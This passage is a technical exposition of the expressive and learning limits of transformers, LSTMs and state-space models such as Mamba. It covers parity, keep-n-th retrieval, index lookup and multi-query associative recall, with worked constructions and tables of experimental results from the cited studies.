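3. In the second layer, one head at the marker gives more weight to odd positions and the other gives more weight to even positions. Both average the values $f_i$, and the model subtracts the second average from the first. Only position $k$ contributes, so the result is positive if $k$ is odd and negative if $k$ is even.

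For the string 1 0 1 1 0, with $n = 6$ and $k = 3$, the second step gives:

| Position $i$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | marker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\max(0, k-i-1)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\max(0, k-i)$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\max(0, k-i+1)$ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $n f_i$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Position 3 stands out only because the string contains three ones, and the token at that position has no effect on the comparison. Since 3 is odd, the answer is "odd".

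When $n$ is even, the final result is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where $c$ sets how strongly the two heads favor their positions. One factor of $1/n$ comes from the value at position $k$, and the other from the attention weight on that position. The model turns $s$ into a probability of about $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{s}{4}$ that the count is odd. In the example, with $c = 1$, this is 0.51. At $n = 100$ the model can't give the right answer a probability above 0.50005. It still chooses correctly every time, and Chiang and Cholak measured perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 bits.

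The construction doesn't carry over directly to ordinary language models, because it assumes several things they lack. The signal $i/n$ isn't standard, and computing it requires knowing the string's length in advance. The signal $\cos(i\pi)$ resembles the usual sine and cosine encodings but alternates faster than any of them. Every position also has to attend to the whole string, because position $i$ needs the total count, but attention in a language model covers only earlier tokens.

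The margin also depends on normalization, the rescaling step that hides the parity of a large count in state-space models. Here it can help, because dividing a tiny result by its own size makes it large again. Chiang and Cholak prove that exact normalization lets the transformer reach any desired confidence at every length. Hahn's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a limited slope, and the slope of exact normalization is unlimited near zero. But software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a typical constant of $10^{-5}$, one normalization step can enlarge a number by a factor of at most 316, so the confidence shrinks again on long strings.

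### What more layers add

Parity lies in TC⁰, so a fixed number of layers is enough. With more layers, the model can instead merge the bits pair by pair, one round per layer, as the parallel scan merges linear updates. A string of 1,024 bits takes ten layers. Each step combines only two bits, so the gap between "even" and "odd" stays the same size at every length. Hahn's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the number of layers grows with the string.

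For harder tasks, the additional layers are probably necessary. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues summarize the known results in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*. Transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. If the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, they can solve the larger class TC¹, which includes deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. If it grows polynomially, they can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

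These results say which weights exist. In practice, transformers usually fail at parity because training doesn't find them.

### What training finds

Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position signals as their exact solution. These models did not learn parity, and neither did models with many other settings. To find out why, Chiang and Cholak started from the exact solution and varied the one weight that computes $k/n$, whose correct value is 1. The loss rose and fell so rapidly around this value that training would be unlikely to find it. For example, if the weight is 1.01, a string with 100 ones produces a count of 101, which gives the wrong answer. At 1.02 the count is 102, and the answer is right again.

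Transformers may learn a rule for parity that fails only on longer strings. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, designed a benchmark that helps check this. They trained each model on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of up to 500. Models trained on the same strings can generalize to longer ones in many ways, and an architecture's tendency toward one of these ways is its inductive bias.

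To separate inductive bias from expressivity, they used two validation sets. A model doesn't train on its validation set, but the scores on it determine the learning rate, when training stops and which version of the model the experimenter keeps. One set had strings of up to 40 symbols, so it gave no hint about longer strings. The other had strings of up to 80, which favors models that extend the rule correctly if training ever produces one. The parity scores, with 50% for guessing, were:

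| Model | Validation up to 40 symbols, average of 10 runs | Validation up to 80 symbols, best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 56% | 60% |
| Plain recurrent network | 71% | 100% |
| LSTM | 90% | 100% |

The plain recurrent network can learn the rule but doesn't do so reliably, as its results had a standard deviation of 24 points across runs. Even the transformer's best run was only slightly better than guessing. Suitable weights may still exist, since the second column also depends on training, but the wrong inductive bias alone doesn't explain the failure.

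The same transformers did well at deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, averaging 97% accuracy, with the best run close to 100%. Both this majority task and parity depend on $k/n$, but the majority answer changes only at one half, while the parity answer changes with each additional one.

### Learning each length separately

In both experiments, the test strings could be longer than the training strings. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found in *On the “Induction Bias” in Sequence Models* that transformers also have trouble when the lengths match. They measured the smallest number of training examples a model needs to learn a task. For each number, they trained 15 models, using three learning rates with five random starting points each, and counted the task as learned if at least one model was almost perfect on new strings. The study took more than 190,000 training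 runs.

They compared a six-layer transformer with a one-layer LSTM and a one-layer linear recurrent model in which each token selects a full matrix. The models saw only the final answer for each string. For parity on strings of mixed lengths, they needed this many examples:

| Model | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
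| LSTM | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Linear recurrent model | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |

The transformer also failed when every string had exactly 20 bits, even though the largest training set contained nearly all of the roughly one million such strings. Six layers are in principle enough to combine up to 64 bits in pairs, so a lack of layers doesn't explain this failure. A two-layer transformer also failed at 20 bits. For strings of up to 10 bits, it needed 807 examples, compared with 549 for the six-layer model.

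To see whether a model reuses what it learns at one length, Ebrahimi and colleagues calculated a sharing factor. This is the total number of examples that separate models need, with one model for each length, divided by the number that a single model needs to learn all the lengths together. A factor well above 1 means examples of one length help with the others, while a factor below 1 means mixing lengths makes learning harder. On addition modulo 5, with strings of up to 10 numbers, the factor was 21 for the LSTM, 35 for the linear recurrent model and 0.82 for the transformer. On permutations of five objects, it was 298, 43 and 1.34, respectively. The transformer's 0.82 probably reflects only the shortest strings, since in the main experiments it never learned addition modulo 5 at length 10.

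A recurrent network applies the same update to every token, so training on 5-bit strings teaches it the update it needs for 20-bit strings. When Ebrahimi and colleagues presented short strings first, their LSTM learned parity for strings of up to 30 bits from 16 examples instead of 54. A transformer can compute its answer from the whole string at once, so it need not use the same method for 10 bits as for 9.

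The models that shared an update across lengths also tended to handle longer strings. On strings twice as long as any in training, the transformer scored at most 0.04 in every setting, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1. The linear recurrent model scored 1.00 on parity for all four ranges of mixed training lengths. The LSTM scored 1.00 after training on up to 5, 10 or 20 bits but only 0.02 after training on up to 30, so sharing an update doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate.

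### Rotations that depend on the tokens

The rotations that Movahedi and colleagues added to a linear recurrent model also work in ordinary attention. Many transformers already use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which turns each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the score between them depends on their distance. Selective RoPE replaces these fixed angles with a running sum of token-dependent angles. If each 1 adds a half turn and other tokens add nothing, the angle between a key and a later query grows by a half turn for every 1 between them. The score keeps its sign if the number of ones is even and reverses it if the number is odd. The attention weight on the first token, for instance, can then be large for one parity and small for the other.

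With Selective RoPE, a single-layer transformer learned parity and solved it for sequences up to slightly longer than those it was trained on. Hahn's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that position signals are independent of the tokens. In Selective RoPE, changing one bit rotates every later query and key by a half turn. The running sum of angles is in effect a recurrence inside the attention layer, and it supplies the token-dependent flip.

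On longer strings, the transformer fell behind the linear recurrent model with the same rotations, probably because attention averages over tokens. Attention weights must sum to 1, so the weight on any single token tends to fall as the string grows, and scores that were large enough in training eventually become too small.

### Writing the running parity into the sequence

The obstacle disappears if the sequence contains the intermediate answers. *Selective Attention Improves Transformer* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) uses a task called Parity\*, in which random bits alternate with the parity so far. The bits 1 0 1 1 have the running parities 1 1 0 1, so the sequence is 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1. The model has to predict only the parities. After the first, each parity is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two tokens before it, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

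A transformer with three layers reached 100% accuracy on Parity\*. It has to attend to only two tokens, and their average is 0, ½ or 1, with ½ meaning "odd". The margin between these values is the same at every length. Leviathan and colleagues chose the task because it needs almost no memory, and they compared it with copying a string, which requires remembering all of it. A perfect score on Parity\* therefore shows that a transformer can compute the XOR of two neighboring tokens, but not whether it can compute the parity of a long string in one pass.

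The result also assumes that the earlier parities in the sequence are correct. A model that generates them itself computes each parity from the previous one, so errors accumulate. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, the model processes only about 37% of 1,000-bit strings without an error.

Language models use the same approach when they write out intermediate steps before an answer, known as chain of thought. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared three ways of labeling parity strings of up to 30 bits and counted the examples each model needed:

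| Model | Final answer only | Running parity as the target at each token | Running parities written out after the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | not learned | 11,700 | 1,000 |
| LSTM | 54 | 2 | 37,100 |
| Linear recurrent model | 70 | 1 | not learned |

In the middle column, the model is trained to output the running parities but never receives them as input. This is the best format for recurrent networks, because each target shows what the state should be after that token, and one 30-bit string contains many examples of the same few updates. The transformer gets the same targets but can't read its earlier answers.

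In the last column, the model writes the running parities after the string and reads each one before producing the next. This format suits the transformer best. To write the third parity, for example, it needs only the second parity, which it has just written, and the third bit of the string. Recurrent networks do badly because the format tests their memory. They read the whole string before they start writing, so they have to reproduce all its bits from a fixed-size state.

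Writing out the steps doesn't make the transformer reuse its method across lengths. Its sharing factor on addition modulo 5 fell to 0.28 in this format, and the model still scored close to guessing on strings of twice the training length. This may be because the next bit it needs always lies $n$ positions back in a string of $n$ bits, so the distance changes with the length. That would fit another of their results, that the transformer needed only 20 examples when all strings had 30 bits. In Parity\*, the bit the model needs is always next to the previous parity.

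A better format for the written steps can help transformers solve parity on strings longer than those they were trained on. Abbe and colleagues designed an "inductive scratchpad", in which the model computes each step from the state reached in the previous one. With this format, transformers trained on up to 30 bits answered correctly on strings of up to 50 or 55 bits, while an earlier method had gained only about ten bits.

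## Keep-n-th: retrieving a token by its position

The answer to parity depends on every bit of the string. In keep-n-th it depends on a single token, and the model has to pick that token out by its position and still have it many steps later. The experimenter fixes n before training, so the model can build it into its weights. From position n onward, the correct output is always the n-th token:

$$y_t = x_n \quad \text{for } t \ge n$$

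With n = 3, the earlier example looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | g | b | k | a | b | d |
| Correct output | none | none | k | k | k | k |

Chiang and Cholak's first-token task is to determine whether a string of bits starts with a 1. Huang and colleagues generalized this task and used 128 different tokens instead of two.

The answer is one of 128 possible tokens, so storing it takes only seven bits. The hard part for a recurrent model is to store the token when it reaches the right position and then keep later tokens from changing it.

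### How Mamba writes a token once

Mamba's step size Δ controls both erasing and writing. For one component of the state, with λ = 1 and a constant write strength, the update is

$$h_t = e^{-\Delta_t}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, x_t$$

A step size near zero therefore preserves the state and keeps the current token out of it, as the original paper, *Mamba* (2023), points out. For keep-n-th, the step size should be large up to position n and close to zero afterwards.

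Mamba computes the step size with the softplus function, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, which is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and close to 0 when $z$ is very negative. If the input includes the position $t$, a linear function of $t$ is enough. For n = 3, the choice $z = 40(3.5 - t)$ gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | g | b | k | a | b | d |
| Step size | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0.000000002 | about 0 | about 0 |
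| Multiplier | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| State | 100 g | 60 b | 20 k | 20 k | 20 k | 20 k |

Each of the first three tokens overwrites the one before it. After the third, the state holds 20 times the vector for k, and the output layer only has to map that vector to its token.

Huang and colleagues prove that a Mamba layer can solve the task if its input includes the position. Their proof simplifies the recurrence so that the step size affects only the erasing. New tokens then keep entering the state after the erasing has stopped, so the proof uses two components and subtracts one from the other. In the example, the first component starts accumulating at position 3 and ends with k + a + b + d. The second starts at position 4 and ends with a + b + d, so subtracting it from the first leaves k.

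Each component gives a token a weight of 0 before a certain position and 1 after it. The two components switch from 0 to 1 one token apart, so the difference between their weights is 1 at position n and 0 everywhere else. The argument needs only one multiplier for the whole state, so it also covers the recurrence in Mamba-2. However, Mamba-2 scored about 1% on keep-n-th when Danieli and colleagues tested all four tasks.

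### Why Mamba needs the position in its input

Mamba computes the settings for erasing, writing and reading from the current token alone, as *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) emphasizes. Without a position signal, it must treat a token the same way wherever it occurs. In the example, b occurs at positions 2 and 5. To protect the stored k, the model must ignore b at position 5 by using a step size near zero for b. But it would then also ignore b at position 3 of another sequence, where b is the answer.

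Mamba can count positions by itself, but it needs another layer to use the count. If every token's vector contains a 1 in the same place, a state component with multiplier 1 adds these up and equals $t$ at position $t$. The multipliers in that layer can't depend on the state, so the count can't influence what the layer stores. A second layer receives the count as part of its input and can compute its step sizes from it. Huang and colleagues prove that Mamba can count this way and use the result to remove the need for a positional encoding by adding a layer. A GRU needs only one layer because its gates can depend on the count in its state.

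### Why a fixed multiplier is not enough

S4D uses the same multiplier at every step, so the weight of a token depends only on how long ago it occurred. With n = 5, the correct answer is the current token at position 5, the previous token at position 6, and the token 45 steps back at position 50. No fixed set of weights can favor all of these at once. A larger state doesn't solve this, since it only adds more weights of the same kind.

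S4D also can't retain tokens selectively. A multiplier close to 1 keeps the fifth token from fading but preserves all the other tokens too.

Huang and colleagues make the comparison precise by calculating how much the state at time $t$ changes when the token at time $j$ changes. Apart from a factor that doesn't depend on $t$, the sensitivities are

$$\text{S4D: } e^{-\lambda (t-j-1)} \qquad\qquad \text{Mamba: } e^{-\lambda \left(\Delta_{j+1} + \dots + \Delta_t\right)}$$

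Both decay exponentially in general, but Mamba can shrink its step sizes after it has stored the right token. If $\lambda$ times the sum of the step sizes never exceeds 0.1, at least 90% of the token's contribution survives, however long the sequence is. Huang and colleagues call this "freezing time".

They found the same mechanism in trained models. As they lengthened the sequences from 10 to 50 tokens, more of the multipliers moved close to 1. In Mamba, most multipliers were near 0 before position n and near 1 from position n onward.

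Huang and colleagues also prove a more general advantage of Mamba over S4D in approximating functions with sudden jumps, such as the weight pattern that keep-n-th requires. For a function that is constant except for $m$ jumps, Mamba's approximation error with $N$ state components shrinks in proportion to $2^{-N/3m}$, so with two jumps, six more components halve the error. S4D's error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so halving it takes twice as many components.

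### Measured accuracy

Huang and colleagues trained one-layer models with n = 5 on random sequences of 50 tokens. To test the recurrence alone, they removed the short convolution and the gate from Mamba and S4D. They scored the output at every position from 5 to 50 and averaged three runs:

| Model | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba with positions | 100% | 9,200 |
| Mamba without positions | 8% | 9,300 |
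| S4D without positions | 9% | 8,800 |
| S4D with positions | 8% | 8,700 |
| Transformer | 100% | 6,400 |

The failing models' scores of 8% and 9% don't show that they can find the fifth token, even though the scores are about ten times the 0.8% expected from picking one of the 128 tokens at random. A model that picks at random among the tokens it has seen so far has a probability of at least 1/5 of being right at position 5, 1/6 at position 6 and so on. Its average over the 46 scored positions is about 6%.

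The result for Mamba also depends on its size. Huang and colleagues varied the width, which is the length of each token's vector, and the number of state components for each entry of that vector. These are the accuracies with positions in the input:

| Width | State components per entry | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 | Length 40 | Length 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 85% | 22% |
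| 8 | 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 28% |
| 8 | 64 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 98% |
| 32 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 8 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The smallest model falls from 100% at length 10 to 22% at length 50, while the wider ones stay accurate. The drop is probably a training problem rather than a lack of memory, because the solution above doesn't need a larger state for longer sequences. The narrow models' scores also vary a lot. With 64 components, the model did much worse at length 40 than at length 50. One average of 58% had a standard error of 37 points, so some runs must have succeeded and others failed. The transformer learned the task at every length and width, usually within about 20 passes through the training data. Mamba with width 32 and 8 components needed 241 passes at length 50.

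The position signal helped S4D on short sequences. At length 10, its narrowest version scored 99% with positions and 8% without them. With positions, it scored only 43% to 46% at length 20 and 3% to 4% at length 50. A fixed multiplier can work if another part of the model uses the position to block all the other tokens before they reach the recurrence. A multiplier of 1 then preserves the one token that gets through. S4D didn't learn this workaround at length 50.

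### Attention on longer sequences

The transformer's perfect scores come from tests at the training length. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers learn the first-token task easily but often fail on longer strings. After training on strings of length 10, their model did barely better than guessing on strings of length 1,000.

The cause is the same dilution of attention weights that probably holds back Selective RoPE on long parity strings. If the first position has an attention score $c$ and all others have a score of 0, the weight on the first position is

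$$\frac{e^c}{e^c + n - 1}$$

where $n$ is here the length of the string, including the marker at its start. With $e^c = 20$, the weight is 69% at length 10 and 2% at length 1,000. Training on short strings gives the model no reason to make $c$ any larger.

Chiang and Cholak fixed this by multiplying all attention scores by $\log n$. With $c = 1$, the weight becomes $n/(2n-1)$, which is above one half at every length. The models then learned to classify strings of length 1,000 perfectly from every training length Chiang and Cholak tried. The change also helped a little in English-to-Vietnamese translation. When they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, the translation score rose from 11.4 to 12.4 on a scale of 0 to 100.

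### When the position is part of the input

In keep-n-th, the model learns during training which position to retrieve the token from. The task is harder if each sequence specifies the position, and the difficulty then depends on whether the position number comes before or after the tokens.

Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, studied both versions with a string of $n$ bits and a number $i$ that specifies which bit to retrieve. If the number comes first, a nonlinear recurrent network needs only one layer, whose size doesn't grow with $n$. The network stores $i$, compares it with the position at each step, and records the bit when the two match.

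A state-space model can't do this in one small layer, even with position signals and unlimited precision. It reads $i$ first, so only its first state $h_1$ depends on $i$. The updates for the bits then merge into a single linear update, as in the parallel scan:

$$h_{\text{final}} = A\, h_1 + b$$

The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ depend on the bits but not on $i$. They would have to encode the whole string so that the output layer could extract any bit from $A h_1 + b$. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that this requires the layer's size to grow at least as fast as some power of $n$.

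Two small layers are enough. The first copies $i$ to every position by summing a value that is $i$ at the first token and 0 elsewhere. Its position-wise part then sets every bit except the $i$-th to 0. The second layer sums the bits, which gives the $i$-th bit. Attention also needs two layers when the number comes first, because in a single layer the last position can't compare $i$ with the positions of the bits.

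If the number comes last, one attention layer is enough. When the model reads the number, it can compare it directly with all earlier positions. A recurrent model now has to store the entire string, because it doesn't know which bit it will need. Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained models of width 16 on both versions. The table gives the average over five runs of the best accuracy each run reached on held-out strings, where guessing gives 50%:

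| Model | Number first, 16 bits | Number first, 64 bits | Number last, 16 bits | Number last, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, one layer | 100% | 100% | 95% | 66% |
| Mamba-2, one layer | 82% | 59% | 99% | 66% |
| Mamba-2, two layers | 100% | 91% | 100% | 69% |
| Attention, one layer | 64% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Attention, two layers | 100% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

When the number came last, the accuracy of the one-layer GRU fell as the string grew, but it retained about as many bits. A model that retains $m$ of 64 bits and guesses the rest has an accuracy of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{m}{128}$, so the GRU's 66% at 64 bits corresponds to about 20 bits retained. Its accuracy at 32 bits was 77%, which corresponds to about 17. With four layers, accuracy at 64 bits rose to 74%, or about 31 bits retained.

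The models that learned the task on 64-bit strings scored about 50% on strings of 32 and 128 bits, so they hadn't learned a rule that works at other lengths. Their position signals were fractions of the training length, so the same signal meant a different position at each length. The choice of signal also affected training. In a separate comparison of nine models that can in theory solve the task at 64 bits, 26 of 27 runs succeeded when the signal was the position and its square, compared with 8 of 27 when it was a learned vector for each position.

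### Why the state must grow in index lookup

If the number comes at the end and the bits are replaced by symbols from any set, the task is index lookup. To solve it, a recurrent model needs a state that grows in proportion to the sequence length. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* with an argument about two people, Alice and Bob.

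Alice has a string of $N$ bits and Bob has a number $i$. Both have a copy of a recurrent model that solves index lookup. Alice runs the model on her string and sends Bob the final state. Bob feeds $i$ into the model, starting from that state, and reads off the $i$-th bit. He could do the same for any other number, so the state must contain all $N$ bits. If it consists of $m$ numbers with $p$ bits each, then

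$$m p \ge N$$

The argument doesn't depend on how the model updates its state, so it applies to LSTMs, Mamba and linear attention, whatever position signals they use. Even a model that answers each input correctly only two thirds of the time needs a state that grows in proportion to $N$. *Repeat After Me* (2024) proves a similar limit for copying, in which the model has to reproduce the whole sequence.

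With unlimited precision, the counting argument fails, because a single number could store the whole string in its digits. Kozachinskiy and colleagues handle this case by limiting the number of arithmetic operations instead of the precision. A small layer may store the string in one number, but it can't extract an arbitrary digit in a few operations. They conclude that no fixed number of small recurrent or state-space layers can solve index lookup for every string length.

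Bhattamishra and colleagues use a one-layer transformer whose width grows only with the logarithm of $N$. They give each position its own vector and also use the vector for position $i$ to represent the number $i$. Exactly perpendicular vectors would need at least $N$ dimensions, but nearly perpendicular vectors are enough, and the number of these that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

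In their construction, the dot product of a position vector with itself is at least ¾, and with any other position vector at most ¼. The model multiplies these scores by a factor $\eta$ before it computes the attention weights. The weight on the correct position is then at least

$$\frac{e^{3\eta/4}}{e^{3\eta/4} + N e^{\eta/4}}$$

This exceeds ¾ if $\eta > 2\ln(3N)$, a threshold of about 14 for 400 tokens and 30 for a million. The model encodes each symbol as a string of bits, so each bit of the average is either at least ¾ or at most ¼, and the next part of the layer rounds it to 1 or 0.

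Kozachinskiy and colleagues need only two numbers per position, $\cos k$ and $\sin k$, because the dot product of the vectors for positions $k$ and $i$ is $\cos(k - i)$, which is largest when $k = i$. However, different positions can have nearly equal scores. Since 44 is almost a multiple of $2\pi$, $\cos 44$ is 0.9998, and the model has to multiply its scores by several thousand to distinguish two positions 44 tokens apart.

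### Index lookup in experiments

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested index lookup with 64 symbols and sequences of 20 to 400 tokens. A one-layer transformer of width 64 reached nearly perfect accuracy within a few thousand training steps. They compared it with an LSTM, Mamba, an earlier state-space model and two kinds of linear attention, which had up to six layers (three for the LSTM) and larger widths. The recurrent models did worse beyond 100 tokens, and at length 200 they still failed after ten times as much training.

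Their theorem doesn't explain these failures. Each token is one of 64 symbols and carries 6 bits, so a sequence of 400 tokens contains 2,400 bits, while a state of 256 numbers with 32 bits each can hold 8,192. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that for a state of 128 numbers with 64 bits each, their bound applies only beyond about 8,000 tokens. At the lengths they tested, the recurrent models had enough space but failed to learn how to use it.

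Bhattamishra and colleagues increased the width of a two-layer Mamba from 32 to 1,024. Its accuracy rose steadily, but even the widest model did much worse than the transformer of width 64. The LSTM stayed at chance beyond 100 tokens at every width. The researchers interpret the gap as a difference in how quickly the models learn, and they leave open whether much larger recurrent models or much longer training would succeed.

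## Associative recall with many queries

In associative recall, the model is given a repeated key, the query, and has to return the value that came with that key. It retrieves the value by content, rather than by position as in index lookup. As in index lookup when the number comes last, a recurrent model has to store the whole list before it knows which part it will need.

### Recall with one query

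The simplest version puts a single query at the end. Fu and colleagues' H3 layer scored 99.8% on this test, almost level with attention and well ahead of older state-space models. Their sequences had 20 tokens and a vocabulary of only 10.

H3 computes a query signal $q$, a key signal $k$ and a value signal $v$ from each token, and combines them with two recurrences whose multipliers don't depend on the tokens:

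$$y = q \odot \text{Store}\big(\text{Shift}(k) \odot v\big)$$

Shift delays the key signal by one position, so it lines up with the value that follows the key. Store accumulates the products and holds them for the rest of the sequence. Suppose one component of the state stores the value of the key a. Its shifted key signal is 1 only if the previous token was a, so only the value after a enters the component. Its query signal is 1 only if the current token is a, so the component affects the output only at those positions.

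This works at any distance between key and query, but each component handles only one key. With a vocabulary of 10, even a narrow model has enough components for every key. The 99.8% therefore doesn't show how H3 would do with thousands of possible keys.

### Why one query misled

H3 is a gated convolution. It sums earlier tokens with weights that depend only on how far back each token is, then applies a gate. S4D's recurrence is also a convolution because its multiplier is fixed.

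Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found in *Zoology* that gated convolutions solved single-query recall perfectly at most sequence lengths, but language models built from them did much worse than transformers at completing rare word pairs that had already occurred in a text. The artificial task was easier than recall in real text in several ways.

In the single-query version of associative recall, the query always comes at the same position. If it follows four key-value pairs, the matching key is always 8, 6, 4 or 2 tokens back, and a model can learn a separate rule for each distance. In real text, a name may recur after ten tokens or, in one example from Arora and colleagues, after more than 700. A model must also do many recalls in one pass over a text, each at its own distance.

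The other difference is vocabulary size. Earlier recall tests had at most about 40 tokens, fewer than the models had dimensions. Such a model can reserve a dimension for each token, as H3 can reserve a component for each key. Language models have vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so their token vectors have to share dimensions.

### The multi-query task

Arora and colleagues designed multi-query associative recall (MQAR) to remove these shortcuts. Their definition covers every position $i$ in a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

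$$\text{if } x_i = x_j \text{ for some } j < i, \text{ output } x_{j+1}$$

Read literally, this is almost the same as the 1-hop task, since every repeated token counts as a query. The data they generate are narrower. For each sequence, the program does the following:

1. It splits the vocabulary of 8,192 tokens into 4,096 keys and 4,096 values, and assigns a random value to each key.
2. It selects $K$ of these pairs and writes them at the start, where they fill the first $2K$ positions.
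3. It places each of the $K$ keys once more at a random later position. A power law makes short distances more likely than long ones, as in real text.
4. It fills the remaining positions with padding.

Because the pairing changes from sequence to sequence, a model can't memorize it during training. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, describe the padding as random tokens from the whole vocabulary. A small example with three pairs and 12 tokens, with letters as keys and digits as values, looks like this:

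| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | K | 3 | D | 8 | M | 1 | 5 | M | D | T | 2 | K |
| Role | key | value | key | value | key | value | padding | query | query | padding | padding | query |
| Correct output | | | | | | | | 1 | 8 | | | 3 |

Only the outputs at the three queries count toward the training loss and accuracy. The distances from the queries to their matching keys are 3, 6 and 11.

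Random padding can repeat a listed key by chance. With 64 pairs in 256 tokens, there are 64 padding tokens, each with a 64/8,192 chance of being a listed key, so a repeat occurs about once every two sequences. The correct answer is still the value from the list, so a model that always copies the token after the key's latest occurrence gets some answers wrong, but fewer than one in 100.

The chance level depends on what the model remembers about the list without matching keys to values. A model that guesses at random among the 8,192 tokens is right 0.01% of the time. One that remembers which values were in the list, but not which key each belongs to, is right $1/K$ of the time, which is 25% for four pairs and 1.6% for 64. A score of 25% is therefore no better than chance with four pairs, but with 64 it shows that the model matches some keys to their values.

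Researchers have since varied the layout. In *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026), the sequence length is exactly $4K$ because an answer slot follows each query. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) use $6K$ in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, and *MDN* (2026) marks the end of the list with a separator token. Scores from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable, even for the same number of pairs.

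### How attention finds the value

The example ends with K, so the model must retrieve the 3 at position 2. Attention can easily find the earlier K at position 1, but the answer is one position later. The model solves this in two steps.

In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and copies that token into a separate part of its vector. Position 2 now holds "3, preceded by K", position 4 holds "8, preceded by D", and position 6 holds "1, preceded by M". In the second layer, the query K attends to position 2, the only position whose preceding token was K, and copies the 3 from there. The queries M and D copy from positions 6 and 4 in the same way.

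This method works at any distance because the match depends only on the tokens. The vectors have to distinguish 8,192 tokens, regardless of the sequence's length. Arora and colleagues prove that attention solves MQAR with a fixed number of layers and with parameters that grow with the square of the vocabulary size but not with the length. Their construction gives each token its own dimension, which would make the vectors far too wide in practice. Nearly perpendicular vectors can distinguish the tokens with far fewer dimensions, as in the index-lookup construction by Bhattamishra and colleagues.

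Attention must focus more sharply as the sequence gets longer. For the matching position to get 90% of the weight, it must score about 6.3 points higher than all the others at length 64 and 8.4 points higher at length 512. The model can widen this gap by scaling up its scores, which takes no additional dimensions.

### Why fixed filters struggle

A convolution computes

$$y_t = \sum_{j \ge 0} f_j \odot u_{t-j}$$

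where $u_{t-j}$ is the vector of the token $j$ steps back, and the filter $f$ is part of the model's weights, so it is the same for every sequence. In the example, the value that M needs lies 2 steps back, the value for D lies 5 steps back, and the value for K 10 steps back. A filter that picks out the token 2 steps back delivers the correct 1 at the query M. At the query D it delivers the padding token 5, and at K the padding token T. In the next sequence, the distances are different again.

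A model with $d$ dimensions could cover $d$ distances by giving each dimension a filter for one distance, but its width would then have to grow with the sequence length. It could instead use H3's method of storing every value and gating by key, but with one component for each key this would take 4,096 components. Attention needs neither the extra width nor the extra components because it computes its weights from the tokens of each new sequence.

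Fixed filters can solve MQAR in principle. Arora and colleagues analyze BaseConv, a minimal gated convolution that can simulate H3, Hyena, RWKV and similar models with a modest increase in size. They prove that BaseConv can solve the task with a number of parameters roughly proportional to $N$, but the number of layers grows as a power of $\log N$. The construction runs many steps of an ordinary search algorithm at once, where the original algorithm would need one layer per token.

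They also prove that a constant number of layers is enough if the filters depend on the input and a sequence has only a limited number of different distances between matching keys. Such a filter has a spike at distance $j$ when two matching keys are $j$ tokens apart. Both theorems show that solutions exist but don't rule out a narrow two-layer gated convolution, so the evidence that such models need more width as sequences get longer comes from training them.

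### The 2023 experiment

Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models with widths from 64 to 512 on sequences of 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens. They trained each model for 64 passes over 100,000 sequences and tested it on 3,000 new ones. They tried four learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 for every architecture and reported the highest accuracy.

Attention solved the task at every length with a width of 64. The gated convolutions (BaseConv, H3, Hyena and an early version of RWKV) exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length, so at length 512 they needed eight times the width that attention did.

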